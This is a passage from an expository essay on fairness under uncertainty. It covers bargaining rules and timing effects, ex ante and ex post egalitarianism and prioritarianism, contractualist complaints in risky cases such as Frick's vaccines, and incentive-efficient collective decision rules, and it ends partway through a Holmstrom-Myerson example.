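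| Equal utilities, as high as possible | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.525, 0.525) |
| Highest product | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.1) | (0.75, 0.3) | (0.525, 0.525) |
| Highest sum | Any split of 1 | (1, 0.1) | Any total of 1.05 within reach | Any total of 1.05 within reach |

To reach (0.525, 0.525), the group plans to choose (0.05, 0.95) in S and (1, 0.1) in T. Person 1 gets so much in T that she can accept almost nothing in S.

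Under the egalitarian rule, both people prefer to decide before the uncertainty resolves. If they wait and T occurs, the rule gives person 1 only 0.1, even though giving her 1 would leave person 2 no worse off. Concavity holds, but linearity fails.

The highest product is Nash's bargaining solution, which the geometric evaluator also chooses when she weights both people equally. Person 2 wants to decide early, but person 1 expects 0.75 from waiting and 0.525 from deciding now, so concavity fails. Even if they decide early, person 1 can make Benjamin's argument when S arises, because the plan leaves her with 0.05 and applying the rule afresh would give her 0.5.

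Myerson proved that any rule that satisfies linearity and Pareto optimality is utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every problem. He also proved that any rule that satisfies concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives is either utilitarian or egalitarian. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a group doesn't change its choice when other options are removed. The Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and Pareto optimality but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must violate concavity for some pair of problems, such as S and T.

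The egalitarian rule passes because the average of two equal allocations is also equal. A group that plans ahead can always choose this average, so applying the rule early never gives anyone less than applying it late. The rule's choice in T shows that it satisfies only a weak form of Pareto optimality, which requires that no available allocation be better for everyone than the chosen one.

The timing of a utilitarian group's decision can still matter when allocations tie. Suppose the group breaks ties by choosing the most equal allocation. If it waits, it picks (0.5, 0.5) in S and expects (0.75, 0.3) overall, but if it decides first, it picks (0.525, 0.525). If it instead takes the midpoint of the tied allocations, it expects (0.75, 0.3) either way. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) show that, for two people, the linear rules that satisfy weak Pareto optimality are exactly the utilitarian ones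 with "egalitarian tie-breaking". This cannot simply mean choosing the most equal allocation, since the outcome for S and T would then depend on timing.

### Why the weights must stay fixed

An example from Baris helps explain why only fixed weights avoid the timing effect. Two travellers in the desert find 10 gallons of water. One has a sound container that holds 9 gallons. The other has a 1-gallon bottle and a leaky container, which holds 2 gallons but loses a gallon for each gallon it keeps. A coin toss decides who gets which equipment. The table shows how many gallons each rule gives them, and what each traveller expects before the toss.

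| Rule | Sound container | Leaky equipment | Expected before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highest sum of proportional shares | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Highest product | 5.5 | 2.75 | 4.125 |
| Highest sum | 9 | 1 | 5 |

If the group picks the division with the highest product, the traveller with the leaky equipment could still give up one gallon and the other would gain two. Before the toss, both would promise to make this trade, since each is equally likely to gain two gallons or lose one. A group that decides after the toss misses such trades unless it weighs one person's gain against another's at the same rate in every problem. This fixed rate gives the weights in Myerson's utilitarian rule.

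A drawback of fixed weights is that they require us to compare different people's utilities. The Nash solution doesn't, since rescaling one person's utility doesn't change the chosen outcome. Baris looks for a rule that keeps this advantage. The normalized, or relative, utilitarian solution measures each person's utility as a share of the most she could get, and maximizes the sum of these shares. His weak linearity condition rules out a timing effect only when each person's maximum is the same across the problems. A later article, *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, derives the solution by replacing Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with weak linearity.

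Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2023) derives the same solution by requiring that a group never be strictly better or worse off for randomizing, along with other standard axioms. The mother would reject the first requirement. Neither Peitler nor Baris removes the timing effect in the desert example. The toss changes the most that each traveller could carry, so weak linearity does not apply, and each traveller expects 4 gallons when they could have expected 5.

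### Equal chances and equal results

When outcomes are uncertain, egalitarians must decide whether to equalize people's prospects or their results. Suppose the mother has a third option besides the gift and the toss, in which a coin decides whether both children get a treat or neither does. An ex ante egalitarian applies her rule to the children's expected utilities. An ex post egalitarian applies it to each possible result and averages the scores. If the rule is the geometric mean, the scores are as follows.

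| Option | Ex ante score | Ex post score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abigail | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.6 |
| Toss for one treat | 0.6 | 0.447 | 0.6 |
| Toss for two treats or none | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An ex ante egalitarian is indifferent between the two tosses, although one of them always gives a treat to one child and not the other. An ex post egalitarian prefers the toss that gives both children a treat or neither to either of the other options.

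Mongin and Pivato describe three responses to this conflict, which are to judge only prospects, to judge only results, or to compromise between the two. If the mother averaged the scores from the first two, she would give the gift 0.447, the toss for one treat 0.524 and the toss for both 0.6, which is probably the order most parents would choose. But she would still violate independence, and Benjamin could still ask for another toss.

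One rule can serve both aims only to a limited extent. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (2011) compares two families of rules. A group using the equally-distributed equivalent replaces each result with the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, then takes the expected value, as in the ex post column above. A group using a generalized utilitarian rule transforms each person's expected utility, then adds up the transformed values. Under certain assumptions about how varied the options are, only utilitarian rules belong to both families.

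### A quadratic rule that prefers the coin

The quadratic formula that Epstein and Segal derive from their axioms shows in more detail how a society can act on a taste for fair chances. For two people whom society treats alike, they give the example

W = A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where A is at least 0 and less than 1. This ranks lotteries in the same way as the squared mean of the two utilities minus (1 − A)/(1 + A) times their variance, so a lower A means a greater dislike of unequal prospects.

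| A | Give the treat to Abigail | Toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 1 (utilitarian limit) | 1.44 | 1.44 |

When A is 0, W is twice the product of the utilities, so the geometric evaluator with two equally weighted parties is a special case. With three or more parties, her product is not quadratic.

Epstein and Segal answer the demand for a second toss with the rule that Machina uses, which keeps what might have happened in the calculation. Their function makes the effect of the past easy to see. Suppose A is 0 and Abigail has just won. Averaging what can still happen with the branch in which Benjamin would have won, and dropping constants, gives the mother a new function to maximize:

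W* = u₁u₂ + u₁ + 0.2u₂

Abigail's utility (u₁) now has an extra weight of 1 and Benjamin's an extra weight of only 0.2. Giving Abigail the treat scores 1.24, tossing again scores 1.08, and giving it to Benjamin scores 0.6. The mother doesn't have to remember the toss, because the two weights capture everything about it that affects her choice. W* is also quadratic, so she can update it again after later tosses. This partly answers Wakker's complaint that a chooser who counts past risks must keep track of her whole history.

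Epstein and Segal think the argument for honouring the first toss is stronger for a society than for an individual, because a government that kept tossing would lose its credibility and because respect for the procedure matters in itself. They also mention reasons for drawing lots besides giving people equal chances. In 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck. The judge at his trial held that lots should have decided who went, partly because nothing else would guard against "partiality and oppression".

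### Whether nature has already tossed the coin

In 1975 Harsanyi raised a further objection to Diamond. Even if random selection is fair, he asked, why should an official lottery be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature"? If society values equal chances, perhaps it should use genetic engineering to shuffle people's genes, which nearly everyone would find absurd.

Epstein and Segal reply that for people who do not yet know which genes they will get, the natural assignment of genes has already served as the lottery. A second draw would be like Benjamin's second toss, and in their model it can make things worse. They add that a utilitarian would be indifferent about shuffling the genes, which seems no less strange.

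The reply is harder to apply when society still has something to decide. Suppose two men differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue, and one of them must go to war. Always drafting the green-eyed man is also random if we start before the men were born, when nobody knew who would have green eyes. Epstein and Segal hold that if society is now indifferent about whom to draft, it should draw lots. If it had followed the eye-colour rule from the beginning, it would not be indifferent. Their theory does not settle when society should start counting, or with what weights.

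The choice of starting point matters because people whose lost prospects were better get less weight afterward. If society starts considering prospects from before birth, someone with a serious inherited illness gets less weight in later decisions than someone without it, because she might have been born healthy. Society can avoid this conclusion by starting from the current coin toss, but it must then explain why it ignores the earlier lottery of birth.

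### When everyone's expectations fall

Epstein and Segal also consider a case in which society can compensate the loser. Two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Society maximizes the product of their utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7.

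Suppose person 1 wins the health. If society now maximizes the product of their utilities again, it gives both units of money to person 2, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If it does this whoever wins, each person's expected utility is only 6.5, so society's attempt to be fair leaves both people worse off in expectation.

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that ex ante prioritarianism, a whole class of moral theories, leads to such losses. Prioritarians hold that benefits matter more the worse off the person who receives them. They apply an increasing function f with diminishing returns, such as the square root, to each person's well-being and add up the results. Ex post prioritarians apply f to final well-being and then take the expected value. Ex ante prioritarians apply f to each person's expected well-being. The geometric evaluator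 is an ex ante prioritarian whose f is the logarithm, since the option with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms.

The usual objection to ex post prioritarianism is that it can make everyone's prospects worse. Suppose Alice can have 1 for certain or an even chance of 1.4 or 0.64. The gamble has a higher expectation, 1.02. But with the square root as f, the gamble scores about 0.992 and the certain option scores 1, so an ex post prioritarian refuses the gamble on her behalf, even if nobody else is affected, while an ex ante prioritarian accepts it.

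Gustafsson's example for ex ante prioritarianism adds Bob, and puts the choice after the chance event.

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| After heads | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 1.4, Bob 0.64 |
| After tails | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 0.64, Bob 1.4 |
| Each person's expectation if we choose it both times | 1 | 1.02 |

Once the coin has landed, no uncertainty remains. The equal option scores 2 and the unequal one about 1.983, so an ex ante prioritarian who judges afresh chooses the equal option whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the toss, however, Alice and Bob would each expect more if the prioritarian always chose the unequal option. Gustafsson shows that, for any f with diminishing returns, some pair of numbers produces this result. Choosing the equal option both times violates his sequential version of the Pareto principle, which forbids a plan if another feasible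 plan gives everyone a higher expectation.

One could object that the better plan is not feasible, because the agent will not carry it out. Gustafsson answers that the agent will abandon it only because she follows the theory we are assessing. Briggs gives a similar reply to Buchak about what Rhoda could do.

### Whether commitment answers the objection

An ex ante prioritarian could avoid the loss by being resolute. She would evaluate whole plans before the toss, see that the unequal plan scores 2√1.02 (about 2.02), and keep to it. Gustafsson has two objections to this defense.

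He first asks why the point before the toss should have special authority, since we could have started the tree earlier. Suppose Alice chooses after heads, Bob chooses after tails, and neither has faced a choice before. If each agent's tree starts with her own first choice, as might seem natural, both trees start after the toss. Alice and Bob then each choose the equal option, and together they again follow the plan that is worse for both. We could prevent this by starting everyone's tree at the beginning of time, but that tree would include histories in which some of us were never born, and it is doubtful that a person has any level of well-being in such a history.

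Gustafsson's other objection is that, after heads, a resolute prioritarian knowingly benefits Alice, who would be better off anyway, instead of Bob. She could let both people have 1, but she gives Alice 1.4 and leaves Bob with 0.64. The gains are close in size, 0.4 for Alice against 0.36 for Bob, and nothing is uncertain any more. We would expect a prioritarian to favour the worse off in such cases, so a theory that favours Alice seems to defeat the purpose of prioritarianism. Gustafsson also doubts that adopting a plan could change the moral value of the outcomes, even if it can change a person's preferences.

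This objection assumes that what might have happened no longer matters, as Benjamin did. Epstein and Segal reject that assumption. The strength of the objection depends on why someone cares about prospects. If she gives priority to the worse off because of how badly their lives go, having had an even chance and lost does not improve Bob's life, and committing to the plan defeats her purpose. If she cares about giving people equal chances, as the mother does, Bob has had his chance, and she can consistently keep to the plan.

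The mother also has an easier case than Gustafsson's agent, because she has only one treat and so never has to refuse an equal division. Her principle is harder to defend when health and money are at stake. If she is resolute, she gives one unit of money each to the healthy person and the sick person, although she could give both to the sick one. When he asks for the other unit, she has to tell him that it is worth twice as much to the winner, and that he might have been the winner himself.

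## What the loser of a fair risk can complain of

Benjamin accused his mother of departing from her own ranking. The sick person who asks for the other unit of money can object on different grounds. He may think that society owes a justification to each person it affects, and that a higher total or product does not justify the outcome to the person who goes without. Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from this thought.

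### Comparing complaints one at a time

Contractualism, as Suikkanen summarizes it in *Contractualism*, holds that an action is right when it is authorized by moral principles that no one could reasonably reject. Whether someone could reasonably reject a principle depends on how her complaint against it compares with other people's complaints against the alternatives. On the usual reading, which Steuwer (2021) sets out in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, the person with the strongest complaint has the most reason to reject a principle, so we should choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

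A contractualist does not add different people's complaints together. In an example of Scanlon's, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Their combined annoyance might outweigh his pain, but a contractualist compares Jones with one viewer at a time, so the station must rescue him.

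We can measure a person's complaint against a risky act ex ante, as the harm she might suffer discounted by how unlikely it is, or ex post, as the harm she actually suffers. Suppose a child's complaint is the gap between the utility of having the treat, which is 1, and the utility of what the child gets instead. If the mother gives the treat to Abigail outright, Benjamin has a complaint of 0.8. If she tosses a coin for it, each child has an ex ante complaint of only 0.4, but the loser still has an ex post complaint of 0.8. A contractualist who counts ex ante complaints therefore shares the mother's preference for the coin, but one who counts ex post complaints has no reason to.

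### Three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends ex ante complaints with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting no protection at all. What happens to one child has no bearing on what happens to another.
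- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed. It is useless for the other 1,000 because of a peculiarity in their genes, and we know who they are.

Frick compares Vaccine 1 with Vaccine 2 in a case where nobody can name the victims, and with Vaccine 3 in a case where we can. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Rüger criticizes Frick's view and suggests utilities of 10 for full health, 8 for life with a paralysed leg and 0 for death. The strongest complaints, measured as shortfalls from full health, are as follows.

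| | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Vaccine 2 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Vaccine 3 | 10 | 10 |

A contractualist who counts ex ante complaints chooses Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3. One who counts ex post complaints chooses Vaccine 1 over either of the others. Vaccine 2 could save all the children, but the probability of this is less than 10^-400, so somebody will almost certainly end up with a complaint of 10.

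The table slightly overstates the complaints against Vaccine 3. Rüger notes that the doomed children would have lived with a paralysed leg under Vaccine 1, so they lose 8, not 10, if we reject it. That is still four times what any other child loses if we choose it.

Frick argues for Vaccine 2 by first considering a case in which Ann is the only child at risk. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected utility of 9.99 and Vaccine 1 gives her 8, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning holds for every other child, and because the results are independent, we can treat the mass vaccination as a million separate choices like Ann's. If Vaccine 2 does not protect a child, we can tell the parents that we did what was best for their child, given what we knew. We could not say this to any of the parents if we had chosen Vaccine 1.

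Frick concludes that contractualists should accept the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives everyone a higher expected utility than every alternative. Scanlon used to judge by ex post complaints but has since changed his position, and he credits an earlier version of Frick's article.

### Victims without names

Defenders of ex post complaints reply that a victim's complaint should not shrink just because we don't know who she is. Rüger alters Vaccine 3 so that we have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 with the gene, but our database fails before anyone reads the names. As far as anybody knows, each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health. The strongest ex ante complaint therefore falls from 10 to 0.01, and Frick's view permits the vaccine. But the database failure is the only change, and the same thousand children will die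 as before.

Suppose a second vaccine has the same defect for a different thousand unknown children. We pick the first vaccine, and then recover the names of the children it will fail. Rüger thinks switching to the second vaccine now would be arbitrary, since it would amount to holding a second lottery. But an ex ante contractualist has to switch, because the strongest complaint against the first vaccine is 10 again, while the strongest against the second is still 0.01. The thousand children are in Benjamin's position, and on this view they get a second lottery.

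The ex ante view also gives people a reason not to find out who a vaccine would harm. Frick allows us to use a vaccine if only a very expensive test could identify its victims. He justifies this to each child by appealing to the limits on what we must spend to learn more, so his justification would not cover a free test. But if we ran the test and learned the names, we would have to give everyone Vaccine 1. Before the test, every child expects 9.99 if we don't run it and 8 if we do, so every child has reason to hope we never run it.

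In Rüger's hardest case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. The heavy glass will deflect the bullets but crack, permanently disfiguring the hostages and leaving each at 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should spare her on any contractualist view, because her loss of 10 outweighs each other hostage's loss of 0.5.

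Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage expects 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the heavy ones. On the ex ante view, you should let him kill the person in the ordinary box. This verdict depends on the number of hostages. With 20 heavy boxes the two options tie, and with fewer, each hostage expects more if he fires at the heavy ones. Rüger finds this disturbing in a contractualist theory, because nobody's disfigurement gets worse when more people are disfigured. Frick calls this counting the numbers "without aggregating".

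Steuwer proposes a position between these two, which he calls objective ex ante contractualism. He asks whether the victim's identity was already settled when we acted, even if no one knew it. The children with the gene were doomed before the database failed, so they keep their full complaint. He tests the idea on three cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A government can stop a deadly pathogen by a method that will cause a Florida man, Bob Johnson, to lose one leg. Otherwise it must put 40 million Californians at risk, in a different way in each case.

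| Risk to the Californians | Ex ante, by what we know | Steuwer's view | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dust cloud will kill the one person with a certain gene | Risk California | Take Bob's leg | Take Bob's leg |
| A roulette wheel that works by pure chance will kill exactly one person | Risk California | Risk California | Take Bob's leg |
| Each person separately has one chance in 40 million of dying | Risk California | Risk California | Take Bob's leg |

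In the last case, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies. If a leg is worth 2 and a life 10, as in the vaccine case, the discounted complaint is 6.3, which is still more than Bob's. Otsuka's own intuition is to take Bob's leg in both the roulette wheel and dust cloud cases.

Steuwer's distinction also matters for coin tosses. If they are truly matters of chance, there is no loser until the coin lands. After that there is a loser, even if the coin is under a cup and nobody has looked, provided that the mother has already said what heads and tails mean.

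### Risks that everyone takes

If we judge risks by ex post complaints, many ordinary activities are difficult to justify. If we allow aviation, a plane will sooner or later crash and kill someone on the ground. She loses far more than someone who has to take a train instead of flying, so by this standard we should ban aviation. The same reasoning counts against building bridges.

Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles which do not add up harms work only in a handful of odd cases. If we applied them to ordinary conduct that puts other people at some risk, they would rule out all action. She thinks many of the principles contractualists have proposed are aggregation under a different name. Elizabeth Ashford, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar also argue that counting ex post complaints forbids too much. James and Kumar count ex ante complaints instead,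 as Frick does.

Sophia Reibetanz suggested a compromise. If we know that somebody will suffer a harm, the victim has a full complaint even though we cannot name her. If we don't know whether anybody will suffer it, we discount the complaint. Steuwer objects with a coin toss in which heads benefits A and harms B, and tails does the reverse. Somebody is certain to lose, so Reibetanz's rule might forbid the toss even though both people want it. But if the coin could also land on its edge and harm nobody, no loss would be certain, and the rule would permit the toss. Steuwer doubts that such a trivial possibility could determine whether the toss is wrong.

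He suggests that ex post contractualists should instead consider whoever turns out worst off, and discount that person's complaint by the chance that she escapes harm. Suppose two people each have an even chance of dying. If one coin decides which of them dies, one is certain to die, so the worst-off person has a complaint of 10. If each has her own coin, both die one time in four, but both also survive one time in four, so the worst-off person's complaint is only 7.5.

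Victor Tadros thinks it matters how losses are distributed over the possible outcomes, even when each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same. Zameska discusses an opposing principle, that we should treat two cases alike if they differ only in how the same expected loss is distributed over the possible outcomes. Some people want ex post contractualists to accept this principle.

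Ex ante complaints have the opposite fault of permitting too many deaths. Frick imagines that Jones is trapped in a mine and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Frick would rescue Jones, because each of the others loses only a reduction in risk of 2 percentage points, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. But with 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his view then goes too far.

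He would add principles from outside contractualism, such as one that takes account of a much greater loss of life. Rüger replies that defenders of ex post complaints could use the same principles to justify Vaccine 2, and he suspects that a theory that needs this much supplementing has little value on its own.

### A plan that must be justifiable at every stage

Once we have given the children Vaccine 2, we have no more decisions to make, but other risky plans require us to act again after we learn who will lose. Suppose we could choose 1,000 of the million children by lot and perform experiments that would kill them but give us a cure for the rest. Before the draw, each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health, so the plan is worth 9.99 to every child, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. This is the same advantage that Vaccine 2 has. After the draw, a thousand named children would have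 to die to spare the others a paralysed leg, and we could not justify carrying out the experiments to those children, whoever they turned out to be.

Frick's decomposition test excludes plans like this one. Roughly, a procedure is permissible only if each action in it is justifiable to everyone at the time we perform it. Vaccine 2 passes because we act only once, while the lottery for experiments fails at its second action.

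Frick's test is the moral counterpart of dynamic separability. It requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable given who stands to lose at that stage, so a victim's earlier chance of escaping does not help justify what we do to her later. An agent who uses the test resembles a sophisticated chooser, since she rejects any plan she could not justify completing.

Like a sophisticated chooser, she forgoes a better prospect. She gives every child Vaccine 1, worth 8, when a plan worth 9.99 to each of them was available. If she should never begin the lottery, the ex ante Pareto principle is false, and Frick's argument from the single child relied on that principle. He could restrict it to plans that need no later act, but he would then have to explain why a later act matters so much. Kerah Gordon-Solmon took up the issue in *Should Contractualists Decompose?*, and Queen's University describes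 her solution as drawing out the core thoughts behind contractualism.

The decomposition test also makes morality depend on the number of acts, which is awkward. Suppose a machine chose the thousand children and killed them at the press of one button. When we press it, each child has an ex ante complaint of only 0.01, so the plan passes the test. We could then do by machine what we may not do by hand, just as the mother who folded back could value her neighbour's toss but not her own. Lethal experiments on children surely wrong them however we choose the victims, but that reason for condemning the machine doesn't depend on the decomposition test.

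### Many small risks in a row

The decomposition test rules out a whole plan because of one stage. Other philosophers have asked whether a plan is permissible because all its stages are. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) argues that two plausible claims are inconsistent. The first is that it is wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save someone else's life. The second is that it is not wrong to expose a person to a tiny risk of death in curing her headache. His reason is that if we keep taking the tiny risk, somebody will probably die.

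Suppose a headache cure kills one patient in a million, and a doctor gives it to ten million people, one after another. Each patient may reasonably want it, since people take similar risks to run errands. But the probability that at least one dies is above 99.99 per cent, and the expected number of deaths is ten. In effect, the doctor has accepted about ten deaths to cure ten million headaches, though she could justify each treatment to the patient who received it.

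Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that risky cases reduce partial aggregation to absurdity and that no adequate version of it exists. Partial aggregation is the view that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but no number of migraines can. Many people who find Scanlon's example of Jones convincing hold some view of this kind.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, answers that Horton's argument does not depend on risk, because similar arguments can be made about cases in which everyone knows what will happen. Wu thinks the real conflict is between partial aggregation and certain principles about choices made over time. He rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with our intuitions about prerogatives, which are permissions to give our own interests extra weight. For example, someone who walks past a hundred collection boxes may be free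 to keep her money at any one of them, but it does not follow that she may give nothing all day.

If Wu is right, we cannot always tell whether a series of acts is permissible by judging each act separately. This helps the mother somewhat, because Benjamin asks her to judge one act on its own. But someone could accept that a series of permissible acts may be wrong as a whole and still insist that a permissible plan cannot contain a wrong act.

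Horton has also posed a "fatal dilemma" for these views, which concerns combining groups of people with competing claims. On one horn, if two groups would each lose to a different rival group, the two losing groups merged together can beat the two winning groups merged together. This resembles the way mixing two lotteries with a third can reverse their order. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends partial aggregation against the charge.

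### What Benjamin is owed

After Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin can say that he goes without and that his mother should justify this to him. Whether she can depends on how she measures complaints. The numbers below measure the strongest complaint either child would have.

| How she measures complaints | Before the toss | After Abigail wins |
|---|---|---|
| By the chances still open | Toss (0.4), not an outright gift (0.8) | Toss again (0.4), not a gift to Abigail (0.8) |
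| By the chances over the whole plan | Toss (0.4), not an outright gift (0.8) | Give it to Abigail (0.4), not toss again (0.6) |
| By the final result | Either (0.8 both ways) | Either (0.8 both ways) |

If the mother counts the chances still open, she must apply the decomposition test the way Benjamin wants. He can reject a gift to Abigail now, because another toss would leave nobody with a complaint above 0.4. So she may not honour a coin toss for a treat, under the same test that rules out choosing children by lottery for lethal experiments.

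If she counts chances over the whole plan, she can tell Benjamin that he had his chance, and that another toss would leave Abigail with a stronger complaint than his. But the children chosen for the experiments also had a chance, and a much better one than Benjamin's, so a contractualist who gives him this answer needs some other reason to spare them.

Final results give her such a reason. One child must go without the treat whatever the mother does, but no child has to die, because Vaccine 1 would save them all. She could therefore count ex ante complaints when she decides whether to hold a draw, and ex post complaints when she decides whether to act on its result. She would toss the coin, because that halves the strongest complaint. Afterward she could give the treat to Abigail, because Abigail now has a claim to it and a new toss would produce another loser with the same loss. She would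 never begin the lottery for experiments, because she would foresee having to stop.

This combination gives plausible answers in both cases, but the mother has to explain why she changes her measure once the coin has landed. She can say that nothing is uncertain any more. Benjamin will reply that another toss would make the outcome uncertain again, and that an even chance is worth as much to him now as it was before the first toss. To refuse him, she has to say that she has already given him that chance, so her choice still depends on what happened earlier.

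Benjamin might also accept the result and ask for a biscuit as compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why we should compensate the victims of risky but useful practices. On that view, Benjamin's complaint was about his chances, and his mother fully met it by tossing a fair coin. If she also cares about final results, it matters to her that he is still 0.8 worse off than his sister, and the fairness of the toss is no reason to refuse him the biscuit.

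## Whether a collective decision rule survives renegotiation

Benjamin only has to persuade his mother, because she alone decides what happens to the treat. In a partnership or committee, a member who dislikes the result of an agreed procedure has to persuade the other members to change it, and they may know things about themselves that this member does not. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, studied which agreements can last in such a group.

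### Rules that depend on what people report

A person's type is what she knows about herself that matters to the decision and that the others don't know. A decision rule specifies a decision, which may be a lottery, for every combination of types. Since each person's type is hidden from the others, the group has to rely on what people report.

Suppose each child is equally likely to be keen on the treat or lukewarm about it, and knows only his or her own type. Going without is worth 0.2 to either type, as before. Having the treat is worth 1 to a keen child and 0.4 to a lukewarm one. The mother could ask both children whether they are keen or lukewarm, give the treat to the one who reports being keener, and toss a coin if they report the same type.

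| What a child expects | Toss a coin | Give it to the keener child |
|---|---|---|
| If keen | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| If lukewarm | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Before learning which | 0.45 | 0.525 |

The second column assumes that the children tell the truth. But a lukewarm child who claims to be keen raises their chance of the treat from 25 to 75 per cent, and their expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.35, so both children would always claim to be keen.

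A rule is incentive compatible if nobody can gain by misreporting her type when the others report theirs truthfully. Write d(t) for the decision that rule d gives when the types are t, uᵢ for person i's utility, and p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) for the probability that person i, knowing her own type tᵢ, gives to the others having types t₋ᵢ. Then, for every true type tᵢ and every false report sᵢ,

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(d(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(d(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ), t)

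where the sums run over the others' possible types. As Čopič (2017), in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules*, explains, a rule that fails its incentive constraints cannot describe the equilibrium outcome of any institution, however cleverly someone designs it. This follows from a result called the revelation principle. Asking the children in a more roundabout way would therefore not help their mother.

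### Six notions of efficiency

One rule dominates another if it gives everyone at least as much and someone more. What this means depends on when we measure what people get.

- Ex post, everyone knows all the types, and person i gets uᵢ(d(t), t).
- At the interim stage, each person knows only her own type and expects Uᵢ(d | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(d(t), t).
- Ex ante, nobody knows any type, and person i expects Uᵢ(d) = Σ p(tᵢ) Uᵢ(d | tᵢ), summing over her own types.

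One rule dominates another at the interim stage if it is at least as good for every type of every person, and ex post if it is at least as good for every person under every combination of types. At each stage, a rule is classically efficient if no other rule dominates it, and incentive-efficient if it is incentive compatible and no other incentive-compatible rule dominates it. Applying these two definitions at each of the three stages gives six notions of efficiency.

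A rule that is better for everyone under every combination of types is also better on average, for each type and for each person. So a rule that dominates another ex post also dominates it at the interim stage, and one that dominates at the interim stage also dominates ex ante. Ex ante efficiency therefore implies interim efficiency, which implies ex post efficiency, with or without incentive constraints. An incentive-compatible rule that is classically efficient is also incentive-efficient at the same stage, but an incentive-efficient rule need not be classically efficient.

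The coin toss meets five of the six standards.

| Stage | Compared with every rule | Compared with incentive-compatible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Dominated by giving it to the keener child | Efficient |
| Interim | Efficient | Efficient |
| Ex post | Efficient | Efficient |

Giving the treat to the keener child does not dominate the toss at the interim stage, because a lukewarm child does worse under it. It is also not incentive compatible. Both types want the treat, so a child will report honestly only if the report does not affect his or her chance of getting it. The two children's chances cannot add up to more than 1, so no incentive-compatible rule can improve on the toss for one child without hurting the other.

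Holmstrom and Myerson set aside ex post incentive efficiency because, they argue, there is no incentive problem once everyone knows everything. Čopič disagrees. He compares a rule only with others under which people would tell the truth, because a rule that would be better if people were honest is not a real alternative if they would lie under it.

Efficient rules maximize weighted sums of people's utilities, and the stages also differ in what the weights can depend on. Ex ante, each person has one fixed weight, as in Myerson's utilitarian rule. At the interim stage, her weight may depend on her own type, and ex post it may depend on everyone's type.

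### A rule that both people vote to replace

Holmstrom and Myerson found that people may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule once they know their own types. In their example, two people choose among decisions A, B and C. Person 1 is of type 1a or 1b and person 2 of type 2a or 2b, and all four combinations are equally likely. Their utilities are as follows.

| Decision | Type 1a | Type 1b | Type 2a | Type 2b |
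|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

The incentive-compatible rule with the highest total ex ante expected utility chooses A when the types are 1a and 2a, C when they are 1b and 2a, and B whenever person 2 is type 2b.

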